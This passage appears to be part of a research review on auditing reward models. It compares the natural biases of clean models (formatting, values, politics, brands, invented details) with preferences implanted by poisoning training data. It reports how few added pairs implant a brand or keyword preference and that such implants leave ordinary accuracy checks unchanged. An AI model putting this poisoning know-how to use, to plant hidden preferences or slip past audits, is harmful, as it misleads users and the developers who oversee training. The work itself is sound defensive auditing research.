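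A shared model family can't explain why a Llama-based reward model would overrate a Gemma policy. Developers had trained all the overrated chatbots on preferences. Such training can teach a policy to produce the features that reward models tend to favour, and another reward model that favours similar features would then overrate that policy too.

Zhu and colleagues suspect that formatting is the cause. In the pairs the reward model labelled, emojis appeared 2.38 times as often in the winning responses as in the losing ones. After they corrected the scores to match the Elo ratings, the ratio fell to 0.61. However, every pair compared a response from the Gemma model with one from GPT-4o-mini, so if the Gemma model uses more emojis, the ratio will rise whenever that model wins more often, whatever the reason. In the single-feature test by Zhang and colleagues, none of the three reward models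 clearly favoured emojis.

Elo ratings are also an imperfect standard, since they come from users' own prompts and reflect users' taste for formatting. Still, a gap of 37 points is too large to dismiss, and it was easy to remove. Retraining on the corrected labels reduced the Skywork model's mismatch from 0.639 to 0.03.

### Do judges favour their own writing?

Most research on self-preference concerns LLM judges. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on 100 tasks. To avoid confusing self-preference with better answers, it compared only responses that two other language models rated about equal in quality. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. The study counted how often the judge chose its own response both times, then subtracted a baseline measured on pairs written by other models.

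Eight models favoured their own responses, nine disfavoured them, and three did neither. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own response both times in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. The average difference across all 20 models was about 2 percentage points, because the positive and negative values nearly cancel.

The baseline can't remove general preferences in style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. It counts each pair of other models' responses in both directions, so it equals half the share of pairs in which the judge chose the same response in both orders. A judge that likes lists and writes more of them than the other models would still appear to favour itself. Likewise, Claude Sonnet 4.5 may prefer some feature that its own responses lack.

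The baseline also shows that one of the three neutral results means very little. Llama-3.2-3B has a baseline of 0.7%, so it chose the same response in both orders only about 1.4% of the time, which left it hardly any opportunity to favour itself.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, separated self-preference from a general taste for machine-written text by reanalysing an experiment by Laurito and colleagues. In that experiment, five language models described products, research papers and films, and the same five models then chose between each description and one written by a person. This gives a table of 25 combinations of writer and judge for each kind of item. If some models' descriptions appeal to every judge, or some judges favour machine-written text in general, whole rows or columns of the table would be higher. Self-preference would raise only the five cells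 in which a model judges its own text.

Those cells were 1.9 points higher on average (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), so Żatuchin detected no preference for a model's own text. The analysis had a 97% chance of detecting a preference of 5 points, but could easily have missed one of 2. The models' shared preference for GPT-4's product descriptions was far larger. All five chose them over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time.

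The five models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may differ. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and declares this as a competing interest. His figures come from public data that others can recheck.

Other studies do find that judges favour their own responses or those of related models. In *CAREBench* (2026), judges were modestly more lenient towards their own family, even after the analysis adjusted for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's responses. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared judges' choices with reference judgements and found that the judges overrated their own responses. According to Żatuchin's summary of that study, rewriting both answers in one style reduced the effect by a third to a half. A good part of the apparent self-preference is therefore a preference for a familiar style.

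A model can also appear to favour its own writing because it repeats its mistakes when judging. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judge models whether programs would pass tests whose outcomes were already known. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly mark it as a pass if GPT-5 had written the program. Because the outcomes were known, this gap can't be explained by GPT-5's programs being better. But a model that misunderstood the task when writing a program may misunderstand it again when checking, even if it has no preference for its own writing.

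Pombal and colleagues also found much stronger self-preference when judges compared two responses than when they scored each one alone. Self-preference figures from pairwise judges are therefore likely to be higher than an auditor should expect from a scalar reward model.

### When a language model writes one side of the pair

If the auditor uses a language model to add the lemonade to human-written answers, only the lemonade answers will contain machine-written phrasing. If the reward model favours machine-written text, as the judges do, it will score the lemonade answer higher in most pairs, even if the lemonade's name has no effect on the score.

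Making both sides machine-written doesn't help if different models wrote them. If the lemonade answers came from Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO and the others from GPT-4o-mini, the Skywork reward model that Zhu and colleagues tested might give the lemonade answers an average win probability near 79%.

Testing clean reference models on the same pairs removes only the part of this error that they share with the suspect model, which isn't enough because clean models vary too much in their sensitivity to style. For instance, the correlation with Qwen2.5-7B's style is 0.37 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B but 0.18 for DeBERTa. If Qwen2.5-7B wrote the lemonade answers, a clean model that strongly favours its style could show a large excess shift and look tampered with.

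Double rewriting with a single language model avoids most of the problem. The auditor can also ask the rewriter to rephrase some answers without naming any drink. Any change in their scores comes from the rewriting alone, and shows how large a false brand effect rewriting could produce. The auditor can then repeat the whole test with a rewriter from another model family, since a real preference for the lemonade should still appear.

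## What do clean reward models already prefer in politics, values and features nobody listed?

Someone who corrupts a reward model probably wants it to favour a company, a cause or a politician rather than longer answers, so an auditor's baseline has to cover preferences about content as well as style. Clean reward models already have many preferences about content. The values they favour depend partly on the language model they are built on, and three older reward models leaned left on most political topics. An automated search of one leading model found ten further preferences, including one for triple spaces between words. Auditors would most like to have figures on brand preferences, but almost none exist.

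### Freedom or love

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading public reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma 2. The models scored single words as answers to 54 prompts. Half of the prompts asked for the best thing ("What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?") and half for the worst. The words came from dictionaries that psychologists use to measure values. One dictionary separates words about individual achievement, or "agency" ("success", "skills"), from words about relationships, or "communion" ("love", "friends").

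When prompted for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the models were prompted for the worst thing, so the models were responding to what the words mean. The effect was medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

The Llama-based models favor agency only relative to the Gemma-based models. Their ten highest-scoring answers included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

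A second dictionary, which covers five moral concerns, gave a less clear result. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher. But these differences kept their direction when the prompt asked for the worst thing instead of the best. If a reward model rates "loyalty" highly as both the best and the worst thing in the world, its score may reflect a bias toward the word rather than the value.

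### Tracing the difference to the base model

The researchers looked for the same difference in the base models. They calculated how likely the chat versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 were to answer the prompts with each of 82 agency and communion nouns. Llama favoured agency and Gemma communion, as in the reward models. The pretrained versions, which had not been trained to follow instructions, differed in the same way.

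They also compared the two models' entire shared vocabulary by rearranging the formula for the optimal policy to give the score:

score = β × ln(new probability / old probability) + a constant for the prompt

With Gemma's probabilities as the old ones and Llama's as the new ones, this gives the scores of an imaginary reward model that would turn Gemma into Llama. The trouble is that rare junk dominates the result. A string to which Gemma gives one chance in a trillion and Llama one in a billion has a log ratio of 6.9, although neither model would ever write it. The researchers therefore weighted the ratio by the average of the two probabilities, p for Gemma and q for Llama:

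weighted score = ½(p + q) × ln(q / p)

The junk string now scores almost zero, while a word with p = 0.3 and q = 0.6 scores 0.31. Of about 85,500 shared tokens (words, word fragments and symbols), "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest. "Love" was also one of the two lowest-scoring tokens in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models. The models ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

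The researchers tested the weighted score on a preference they had implanted. They trained a copy of Gemma to answer the prompts with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". When they compared the copy with the original, all ten words ranked in the top ten.

### Training on the same data

Public reward models differ in their training data as well as their base models. To separate these effects, the researchers trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data with identical settings. With about 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap between the Llama and Gemma models in agency and communion was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then persisted.

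More data helped, but in runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a different collection, it took roughly 100,000 to overcome the difference. Even that was not enough for a reward model built on Qwen, which favoured communion more strongly than the Gemma one and still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs. A Llama model and a Gemma model that other developers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs also differed markedly. Their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its preferences.

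Reward models may inherit a preference for certain languages in the same way. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that a Qwen-based reward model scored most consistently when prompted in Chinese, while Llama- and Gemma-based models leaned towards English. The paper suggests pretraining data as the cause but does not test this.

An auditor who compares a suspect Llama-based reward model only with Gemma-based reference models could conclude that someone implanted a political preference for "freedom" when the model inherited it from Llama. Matching the training data isn't enough to prevent this mistake, so the reference models should also share the suspect's base model.

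### Left and right

The main study of reward models' politics, *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024), used 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5. Each pair gave a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on one topic, in similar style and length. Three public reward models of the time all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

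The lean grew with size across the three reward models, but they also differed in training data and method, and chance alone would produce that order one time in six. The researchers also trained their own reward models, using three sizes of one base model and four sets of true and false statements with the political content removed. These models are better evidence on size. Their average score favoured the left in 11 of the 12 combinations, usually by more in the larger models.

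It is unclear why training on facts produces a political lean. The researchers tested whether style could explain it by training a simple model that uses only short word sequences. That model leaned the same way on just one of the four datasets.

The lean also varies by topic. The table gives the average score advantage of right-leaning statements, which is the paper's overall coefficient plus the coefficient for each topic. A negative number means left-leaning statements scored higher on average. The two columns are on different scales, so only the signs and the order within a column are comparable.

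| Topic | Three public reward models | Models trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The public models may be neutral on taxation, since 0.13 is only about one standard error from zero. (The paper gives no standard error for the sum, but its other figures imply about 0.12.) The lean on climate change is large, but the left-leaning statements may be more accurate, in which case a reward model should prefer them. GPT-3.5 may also have argued one side better than the other.

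A suspect model that favoured the left on climate policy would therefore be unremarkable beside these three, but the same lean on taxation would stand out. It is not known whether this holds for current reward models, and recent audits of chatbots are a poor substitute for testing them. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six chat models leaned left by default but moved to the right when the prompt described the user as a conservative Republican. The models that leaned furthest left moved the most. An auditor should therefore keep the apparent user the same in every political probe.

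### Whose opinions do reward models match?

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven public reward models with the answers of 60 demographic groups to American opinion surveys. The reward model scored each answer option, and a formula turned the scores into shares:

share of an option = e^(its score) / (sum of e^(score) over all options)

Elle then measured how close these shares were to the shares of each group that chose each option.

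How closely a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model. On a second dataset, agreement with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of this range may come from the scale of the scores. Two options with scores of 1 and 0 get shares of 73% and 27%, while scores of 10 and 0 would give almost 100% and 0%, even though the model prefers the same option in both cases.

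The order of the groups was more stable. The reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. The average rank correlation between models was 0.67. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups.

This seems inconsistent with the leftward lean, especially as two of the three public models that Fulay and colleagues tested seem to be among Elle's seven. One possible explanation is that a group whose answers are spread evenly over the options will match any reward model that scores those options almost equally, whatever the model's politics. Groups with more extreme ideologies, whose answers are presumably less evenly spread, matched worse. The survey results therefore don't show that these reward models would favour conservative statements.

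### Brands, countries and people

There are few published measurements of how clean reward models score brands. Hahm and colleagues implanted preferences for Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike, but their test of four clean reward models covered the keyword "AI", not brands.

The 2025 study by Christian and colleagues provides the closest thing to a baseline for named items. It used ten reward models to score about 7,500 things, people and concepts from Wikipedia as answers to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" It then compared the rankings with 1.8 million votes by visitors to a website.

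The reward models often disagreed. Given two random items, a typical pair of models would agree on which is greater about 78% of the time, and a model would agree with the voters about 64% of the time. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but ArmoRM's top item was the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and another model's was "Sports bra". An auditor who had tested only that last model might well have mistaken its top item for a sign of an implanted preference.

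Some of the differences between the reward models and the voters are troubling. "Black people" ranked about 200th with the voters and about 6,600th on average with the reward models. The researchers suspect this is a side effect of training for harmlessness, because rejected examples may mention identity groups disproportionately often.

The same study found that many of the reward models scored common words higher than rare ones, even after accounting for whether a word is positive or negative. If that extends to brands, a clean reward model would score a famous lemonade higher than an obscure one.

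*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports that language models recommended well-known brands almost every time when the products were otherwise identical, but that these brands lost their advantage as soon as quality differed. If reward models behave similarly, a brand probe built from counterfactual pairs would show a large natural preference that matters much less when answers differ in quality.

Whether a model favours a country depends on the question. The language models in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) treated Western industrialised nations as more credible, but were harsher on major military powers, Western or not, when judging breaches of international law. An auditor therefore can't use one baseline figure for a country across all topics.

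Results need careful interpretation when a study changes a name or group in the prompt rather than in the response. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) scored identical responses with a Qwen-based Skywork model while changing only the race or gender in the prompt. Scores were about 0.24 higher with "white" or "male". Because the two scores belong to different prompts, this gap could be an arbitrary constant, and it has no effect on training that compares responses to the same prompt.

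A second comparison removes the constant. Responses written for the "white" prompt scored 0.331 higher with that prompt than with the "black" one. Responses written for the "black" prompt also scored higher with the "white" prompt, but by only 0.153. The difference of 0.178 shows that the reward model favours responses tailored to the group in the prompt, and this preference can affect a policy.

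### Searching for biases nobody listed

All these studies began with a feature that somebody had thought of. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had language models suggest the features instead. They searched Skywork-V2-8B, a Llama-based reward model that led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time, on 20 topics such as Python debugging and conspiracy theories. For each topic, the search works as follows:

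1. Six language models answer a set of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model reads the answers with their scores and proposes features that are more common in the high-scoring ones. Its instructions don't mention biases, so that it won't simply list the famous ones.
3. A rewriter adds each proposed feature to existing answers. The reward model scores both versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges which is better.
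4. The search keeps the features that the reward model likes most and Claude likes least. A language model proposes variations on these, and the test repeats for several rounds.
5. The survivors face new prompts and three rewriters from different companies. The researchers then remove duplicates and anything that people wouldn't mind.

A feature counts as a bias if its reward shift is positive and its win rate with Claude is below 50%. Most original answers lack the feature, so the researchers normally use them as the version without it. The edited versions are single rewrites, and any side effect that all three rewriters share would count towards the feature.

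The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. Ten of them were statistically significant for both the reward model and Claude on a final set of unseen prompts. The reward model favoured triple spaces between words in answers about political opinions, and invented quotations from officials in answers about made-up events. One item on the list, advice to see a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory is causing distress, is not clearly a fault.

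The search found the reward model's preference for extra spaces partly by luck. One sampled answer contained a typo, so the language model proposed "spelling errors", which shifted the reward by −0.40. The next variation, doubled words, shifted it by −0.76. Extra spaces shifted it by +0.91 and triple spaces by +0.41, while Claude preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time.

The invented quotations led the researchers to test the broader feature of false but plausible details about an event that never happened. These details raised the reward by an average of 2.52 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater would be expected to choose the invented details 93% of the time, but Claude chose them in 16% of pairs.

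For comparison, lists raised the same reward model's score by 2.30 points in how-to guides but by only 0.02 on a broad mixture of prompts. So an unlisted preference can be as large as a well-known one, and even a well-known preference can nearly disappear when the prompts change.

### Would the search find an implant?

Wang and colleagues tested the proposal step with biases they had injected. They added a fixed bonus to the score of any response with a chosen feature, plus random noise, and checked whether the language model proposed that feature. The three features were an opening such as "Sure", section headings, and lists.

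The reported results are success rates under different conditions, not a total number of features recovered. Each rate rests on only ten attempts, so when the measured rate is 50%, the true rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 76%. The language model could still name the right feature when the bonus was tiny compared with the noise, but this suggests that it was partly guessing from what the responses looked like, and a list is easy to guess.

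Success was highest when some responses had the feature and others didn't, and low when almost none did. This is a serious weakness for finding a hidden brand preference, because if none of the sampled answers mentions the lemonade, nothing would lead the language model to propose it.

*RewardExplainer*, by He and colleagues, has a similar limitation. It trains a language model to name the features that made the reward model prefer one of two responses. A feature passes if adding it to the losing response raises the score and removing it from the winning response lowers the score. The language model then trains on its own successes and failures, so it can explain new pairs without rewriting them.

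For the reward model FsfairX, this training raised the share of features that passed both tests from about 32% to between 44% and 48%, so more than half still fail. If the edits moved scores up or down at random, 25% would pass. The explainer can name only features that differ between the two responses it is given.

Scoring every token in the vocabulary avoids this problem because it doesn't require any response to contain the word. An auditor could use it to find a preference for a one-token brand name, but it would miss longer names and preferences that appear only in full answers.

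### What an incomplete catalogue means for the baseline

*BiasScope* (2026), an automated search for biases in language models acting as judges, found fewer new biases in each later round, which the paper takes as a sign that few were left to discover. But there may be others that this kind of search can't propose. Wang and colleagues say they have probably not found every bias even in the one reward model they studied.

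A catalogue of known biases can therefore show that a preference is common, but a preference's absence from it is weak evidence of tampering. Before the search, an auditor who noticed that Skywork-V2-8B gave higher scores to triple spaces would have found no precedent and might have suspected a hidden trigger. The auditor has to test the same feature on reference models to learn whether such a preference is normal. This is the only option for brand preferences, because the catalogue has almost no entries for them, although they are among the preferences an attacker is most likely to want.

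## How large are implanted preferences beside the natural ones?

In three experiments, researchers gave the same pairs of responses to clean and corrupted reward models. The corrupted models typically favoured the implanted feature in 77% to 90% of pairs. Natural preferences for bold text and lists can be just as strong, so a high rate alone isn't enough to identify an implanted preference. The difference between corrupted and clean models is more informative, and it ranged from about 25 to 66 percentage points.

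### Named companies and causes

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) implanted preferences for replies that mention a chosen name in a chosen tone, either favourable or critical. The names were Antifa, Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell. The researchers corrupted two public datasets by adding pairs of replies. The part of HH-RLHF they used has about 44,000 human comparisons of an AI assistant's replies, and SHP has about 349,000 pairs of Reddit replies ranked by users' votes. The added pairs amounted to 4.6% of the HH-RLHF data and 1% of SHP.

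The reward models are old and have 3 billion parameters, but the design is close to ideal because each corrupted model has a clean counterpart with the same base model, settings and original data. The added pairs are the only deliberate difference between them.

For the probe, the language model PaLM 2 rewrote the better reply to each prompt so that it mentioned the name. In one example, advice on avoiding wrinkles ends with a remark about how long Coca-Cola has been preventing thirst. The reward model then scored the rewrite and the original. The added training pairs did not include this comparison, so the corrupted models could not have memorised the result. The figures below are averages over the six names and both tones.

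| Dataset | Win rate, clean model | Win rate, corrupted models | Excess | Accuracy on ordinary pairs, clean and corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 22.2% | 87.8% | 65.6 points | 71.8% and 71.8% |
| SHP | 64.7% | 89.8% | 25.1 points | 72.6% and 72.7% |

Suppose an auditor flags any model whose win rate is above 60%. The auditor would catch both kinds of corrupted model but would also flag the clean SHP model. Raising the threshold to 70% would avoid this false positive, but the auditor would then miss an implant that raised the HH-RLHF win rate by 43 points, from 22% to 65%.

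The corrupted models reach nearly the same win rate on both datasets, so the excess differs mainly because the clean models start far apart. Part of the difference is a ceiling effect, since a model that starts at 64.7% can gain at most 35.3 points. Odds have no ceiling, and the effect was still larger on HH-RLHF, where the implants multiplied the odds of the rewrite winning by about 25, compared with about 5 on SHP.

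The clean SHP model's 64.7% probably has little to do with the names. Favourable and critical rewrites both beat the original reply (62.1% and 67.4% of the time), and the model chose between the two tones almost evenly. PaLM 2 wrote both rewrites, while Reddit users wrote the originals, so the model may have favoured machine-written text.

Accuracy on ordinary pairs hardly changed on either dataset, so developers' standard check would have missed the implants.

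### Rival names also gained

The researchers then replaced each name with a similar one, such as Pepsi for Coca-Cola or BP for Shell, and tested the corrupted models again. Replies with the substitute names scored higher than the originals in 63.8% of pairs on HH-RLHF and 75.4% on SHP. These rates are 24.0 and 14.4 points lower than for the target names, so the implanted preferences were partly specific to the target names.

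But on HH-RLHF, the substitutes still won about 42 points more often than the target names did under the clean model. Baumgärtner and colleagues don't report how the clean model scored the substitutes. If it scored them about the same as the target names, nearly two-thirds of the excess came from something both sets of rewrites share, such as an abrupt mention of a company or PaLM 2's phrasing.

A model trained to favour one brand may also favour its rivals, so finding that rival brands also win in the lemonade test wouldn't show that the model has no implanted preference. In the models trained to favour praise of Coca-Cola, replies that praised it won 97.0% of the time on HH-RLHF, and replies with Pepsi in its place won 86.4%. Comparing the two brands would show a gap of only about 11 points. Comparing both figures with those from clean reference models would show whether both are too high.

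Length is another possible explanation. On HH-RLHF, the rewrite is the longer reply in 76.8% of the probe pairs. The clean model picked the rewrite in only 22.2%, so a natural preference for length can't explain the result. The corrupted models could still have learned to reward length along with the name, since the replies in the added data were also longer. On SHP, the rewrite is longer in only 56.8% of the pairs, so length is a less likely explanation there.

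### Bold text and lists

Zhang and colleagues implanted preferences for formats that reward models often favor anyway. For each format, they removed the responses containing it from UltraFeedback data, then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred response had the format and the other was the same text without it. They tested the resulting models on the same 200 pairs per format that they had used to survey existing reward models.

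| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Win rate for bold text | Win rate for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | Not reported | 79.5% |

The dataset had 71,600 pairs, so these shares correspond to about 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 added pairs. With 200 test pairs, each win rate has a margin of error of up to 7 points. Chance could therefore explain the rise from 57.5% to 61.0% for bold text, but not the rise to 88.0%. For lists, even the smallest share had a clear effect.

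None of these results looks suspicious compared with those of other clean reward models. The win rates of 77.5% for lists and 88.0% for bold text fall within the ranges for the survey's three conventional reward models (50.5–84% and 77.5–98%). The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured structure even more often, though on different pairs. Only comparison with the clean counterpart reveals that 500 added pairs raised the win rate by 26.5 points for lists and 30.5 for bold text.

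Ordinary data can produce preferences at least as strong as these. When Zhang and colleagues left the formatted responses in the training data, the win rate was 89.0% for bold text and 92.5% for lists. Their paper doesn't make clear whether that data also included the added pairs. If it didn't, ordinary data produced a stronger preference for lists than any of the implants. Even if the pairs were included, ordinary data contributed to the list result, because a reward model trained on the filtered data with 0.70% bold pairs and 1.40% list pairs reached only 83.0% for bold text and 80.0% for lists.

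*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes training data that includes both kinds of added pair and reports the same 89.0% and 92.5%. Its figures for two other methods also match the earlier paper's to the last decimal, so it apparently reprints those results and does not independently confirm them. Its only new win rates are for its own correction method, 51.2% for bold text and 52.0% for lists. These suggest that a developer who knows which feature to target can remove such a preference.

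### A keyword, with no false labels

Hahm and colleagues corrupted the language model that wrote the responses but didn't change the labelling. That model's good answers tended to contain "AI" and its poor ones didn't, so correct labels could still favour responses containing the keyword.

The keyword still predicted those labels very well. When only one answer in a pair contained "AI", that answer won 99.7% of the time, compared with 65.5% for answers with lists in ordinary data.

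If the keyword "AI" were the only difference between the answers, the reward model would fit the labels best by giving it a bonus of ln(99.7/0.3), or nearly 6 points. The average difference on new pairs with similar content was only 0.61 points, probably because quality also predicted the winner, so the reward model could fit most of the labels without the keyword.

People's choices would have had the same effect. Twenty online workers chose the best and worst of four answers to each of 1,000 prompts. In 36.05% of the usable cases, the best answer contained "AI" and the worst didn't, while the reverse happened in 1.31%.

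The effect depended on the link between the keyword and quality. When the answers with "AI" were only slightly better than the others, best-of-N selection with the resulting reward model still raised their share from 11.0% at N = 1 to 33.2% at N = 16. The share didn't rise when the two groups were about equal in quality.

The four outside reward models mentioned earlier provide the clean comparison. They scored the same pairs and favoured the version without "AI". The last column below shows each model's average difference divided by the standard deviation of all its scores.

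| Reward model | Win rate with "AI" | Shift in points | Standardised shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the keyword pairs | 76.9% | +0.61 | +0.36 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 24.2% | −4.52 | −0.48 |
| URM | 12.9% | −1.57 | −0.65 |
| QRM | 30.3% | −0.36 | −0.53 |
| SARM | 13.8% | −0.03 | −0.4 to −1.1 |

(SARM's scores are so small that rounding leaves its standardised shift uncertain.)

Skywork-V2-8B's natural bias against the keyword and the implanted preference are much closer in size when standardised than in raw points, where the natural bias is seven times as large, because Skywork-V2-8B's scores are far more spread out. The corrupted model's standardised shift of +0.36 is notable only because the normal value is below zero. The first three outside models average −0.55, so the excess shift is about 0.9 standard deviations. The excess in win rate is between 47 and 64 points, depending on the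 outside model.

The outside models match the corrupted one less closely than the clean counterparts match theirs in the other two experiments. They come from other developers and were trained on other data, which could explain some of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it, since all four have a strong preference in the opposite direction.

The comparison also requires pairs with similar content. When the same four outside reward models scored the corrupted language model's own answers, they gave higher average scores to answers containing "AI". For Skywork-V2-8B, the averages were −6.34 with the keyword and −37.4 without it. The answers with "AI" were better, so comparing only the averages would have made four clean reward models look corrupted.

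### How much corrupted data does it take?

More corrupted data usually produces a stronger preference, but the share of corrupted data poorly predicts how strong the preference will be. For lists, the first 100 added pairs raised the win rate by 20.5 points and the next 900 by only 8. For bold text, most of the increase came between 250 and 500 pairs. Zhang and colleagues report one result for each share, so some of these differences may be due to chance variation between training runs.

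When Baumgärtner and colleagues halved the number of pairs added to HH-RLHF to 1,000, the average win rate fell only from 87.8% to 86.2%. On SHP, cutting the added pairs from 3,500 to 2,000 lowered it from 89.8% to 78.7%. The results also varied more from name to name with fewer pairs, so a small number of pairs can work well for one name and poorly for another.

Hahm and colleagues found a similar levelling off. Ordinary data with 5% keyword pairs mixed in amplified the keyword about as much as the original dataset, which had 41%.

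One reason why small shares can be enough is that the added pairs are so consistent. Suppose two responses differ only in one feature, and the response with the feature wins a share w of the time. The bonus that fits the labels best is:

best-fitting bonus = ln(w / (1 − w))

The bonus is 0.85 points at w = 70% and 4.6 points at w = 99%. At w = 100% it has no upper limit, because a larger bonus always lowers the penalty a little further. In practice, the bonus stops growing when training ends. Zhang's added pairs had w = 100%, and the researchers had removed the ordinary responses that might have contradicted them.

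Li and colleagues tried a much less consistent signal. In some of the training pairs, they added the opening "Yes, you are right." to one response, choosing the preferred response 70% of the time and the rejected one 30%. They measured the effect by comparing the reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs with its accuracy on pairs where the worse response had the flattering opening.

With the opening in 80% of the training examples, accuracy fell from 86.4% to 79.7%. When the opening was split evenly between preferred and rejected responses, accuracy fell by only 1.0 point, so the preference accounts for most of the larger drop. With the opening in 40% of the examples, accuracy fell by 1.8 points, no more than the 2.2 points when it was split evenly. These results can't be compared directly with Zhang's because a drop in accuracy isn't a win rate. But they suggest that a feature can appear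 in a large share of the data and still have little effect if it is only weakly correlated with the labels.

The size of an implanted preference also depends on the training method. Hahm and colleagues trained three more reward models on the keyword data, using methods meant to make reward models harder to exploit. The win rates for "AI" were 62.6%, 87.0% and 96.8%, compared with 76.9% for the standard method. The highest came from WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models. An auditor therefore can't infer the amount of corrupted data from the size of a preference.

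### What the implants did to policies

Baumgärtner and colleagues trained policies with their corrupted reward models by repeatedly sampling 32 replies and training on the highest-scoring one. They called an implant successful if the share of replies with the wanted mention kept growing and reached at least 10% after three rounds. By this standard, 18 of 24 succeeded. Only one of the 18 used a reward model with a win rate below 82.8%.

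A higher win rate did not guarantee a larger increase in the implanted behavior, though. On SHP, the reward models for praise of Pfizer and praise of Coca-Cola had similar win rates (94.6% and 94.0%). The share of replies praising Pfizer rose from 29.8% to 99.5%, but the share praising Coca-Cola rose only from 3.2% to 6.1%. Best-of-N can only select from replies the policy writes, and the policies differed in how often they produced the praise to begin with.

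The keyword experiment gave a similar result. Reinforcement learning had raised the share of answers with "AI" to 100% in a policy that Hahm and colleagues had trained to use the word. When they started with two clean policies and used reward models trained on the same keyword data, the share rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. (These figures are for the point in training when answer quality was highest.)

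An ordinary reward model can change a policy's formatting as much as a corrupted one. Zhang and colleagues started with a policy that used bold text in 0.4% of its answers and lists in 27%. They trained it by having the reward model with both implants repeatedly rank the policy's latest answers. Bold text rose to 26.9% and lists to 55.6%. Other researchers had trained the same starting policy by the same method, but with a reward model built from a larger collection of ordinary data. Their policy used bold text more often (41.5%) and lists somewhat less often (48.7%).

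### Natural and implanted sizes side by side

The table below should be read one row at a time. All the models in a row scored the same pairs. The difference between the corrupted model and its clean counterpart is the best estimate of the implant's effect. The other clean reward models differ from the corrupted model in training data and often in base model. An auditor without a clean counterpart would have only their range for comparison.

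| Feature | Clean counterpart | Other clean reward models | Corrupted model | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entity, HH-RLHF | 22.2% | Not measured | 87.8% | Baumgärtner and colleagues |
| Named entity, SHP | 64.7% | Not measured | 89.8% | Baumgärtner and colleagues |
| Bold text, 0.70% added pairs | 57.5% | 77.5–98% | 88.0% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Lists, 0.70% added pairs | 51.0% | 50.5–84% | 77.5% | Zhang and colleagues |
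| The word "AI" | Not measured | 12.9–30.3% | 76.9% | Hahm and colleagues |
| Length | Not measured | 60.1% | Not implanted | Bharadwaj and colleagues |
| Vagueness | Not measured | About 61% | Not implanted | Bharadwaj and colleagues |
| Jargon | Not measured | 47.5% | Not implanted | Bharadwaj and colleagues |

Figures in different rows come from different prompts, rewrites and reward models. The 88.0% for bold text and the 87.8% for named entities don't show that the two implants were equally strong, because their clean counterparts started 35 percentage points apart. The table leaves out shifts in reward score because the scales differ between reward models, and only the keyword experiment reports the standard deviations needed to put the shifts on a common scale.

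Comparing the corrupted model with the other clean reward models would reveal the keyword implant immediately, since the corrupted model is more than 46 points above the highest of them. The same comparison would not reveal an implanted preference for bold text or lists. It might or might not reveal one for a brand, because none of the three experiments tested a brand on a range of clean reward models, so we don't know how widely their natural preferences for brands vary.

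## How can an auditor decide that a preference is not natural?

The auditor has to show that the suspect model favours the lemonade much more than clean reward models do, and that the gap isn't the kind of oddity that every clean model has. That takes reference models, a placebo and statistics. No published study seems to have applied all three to reward models, so the procedure below combines parts of several studies.

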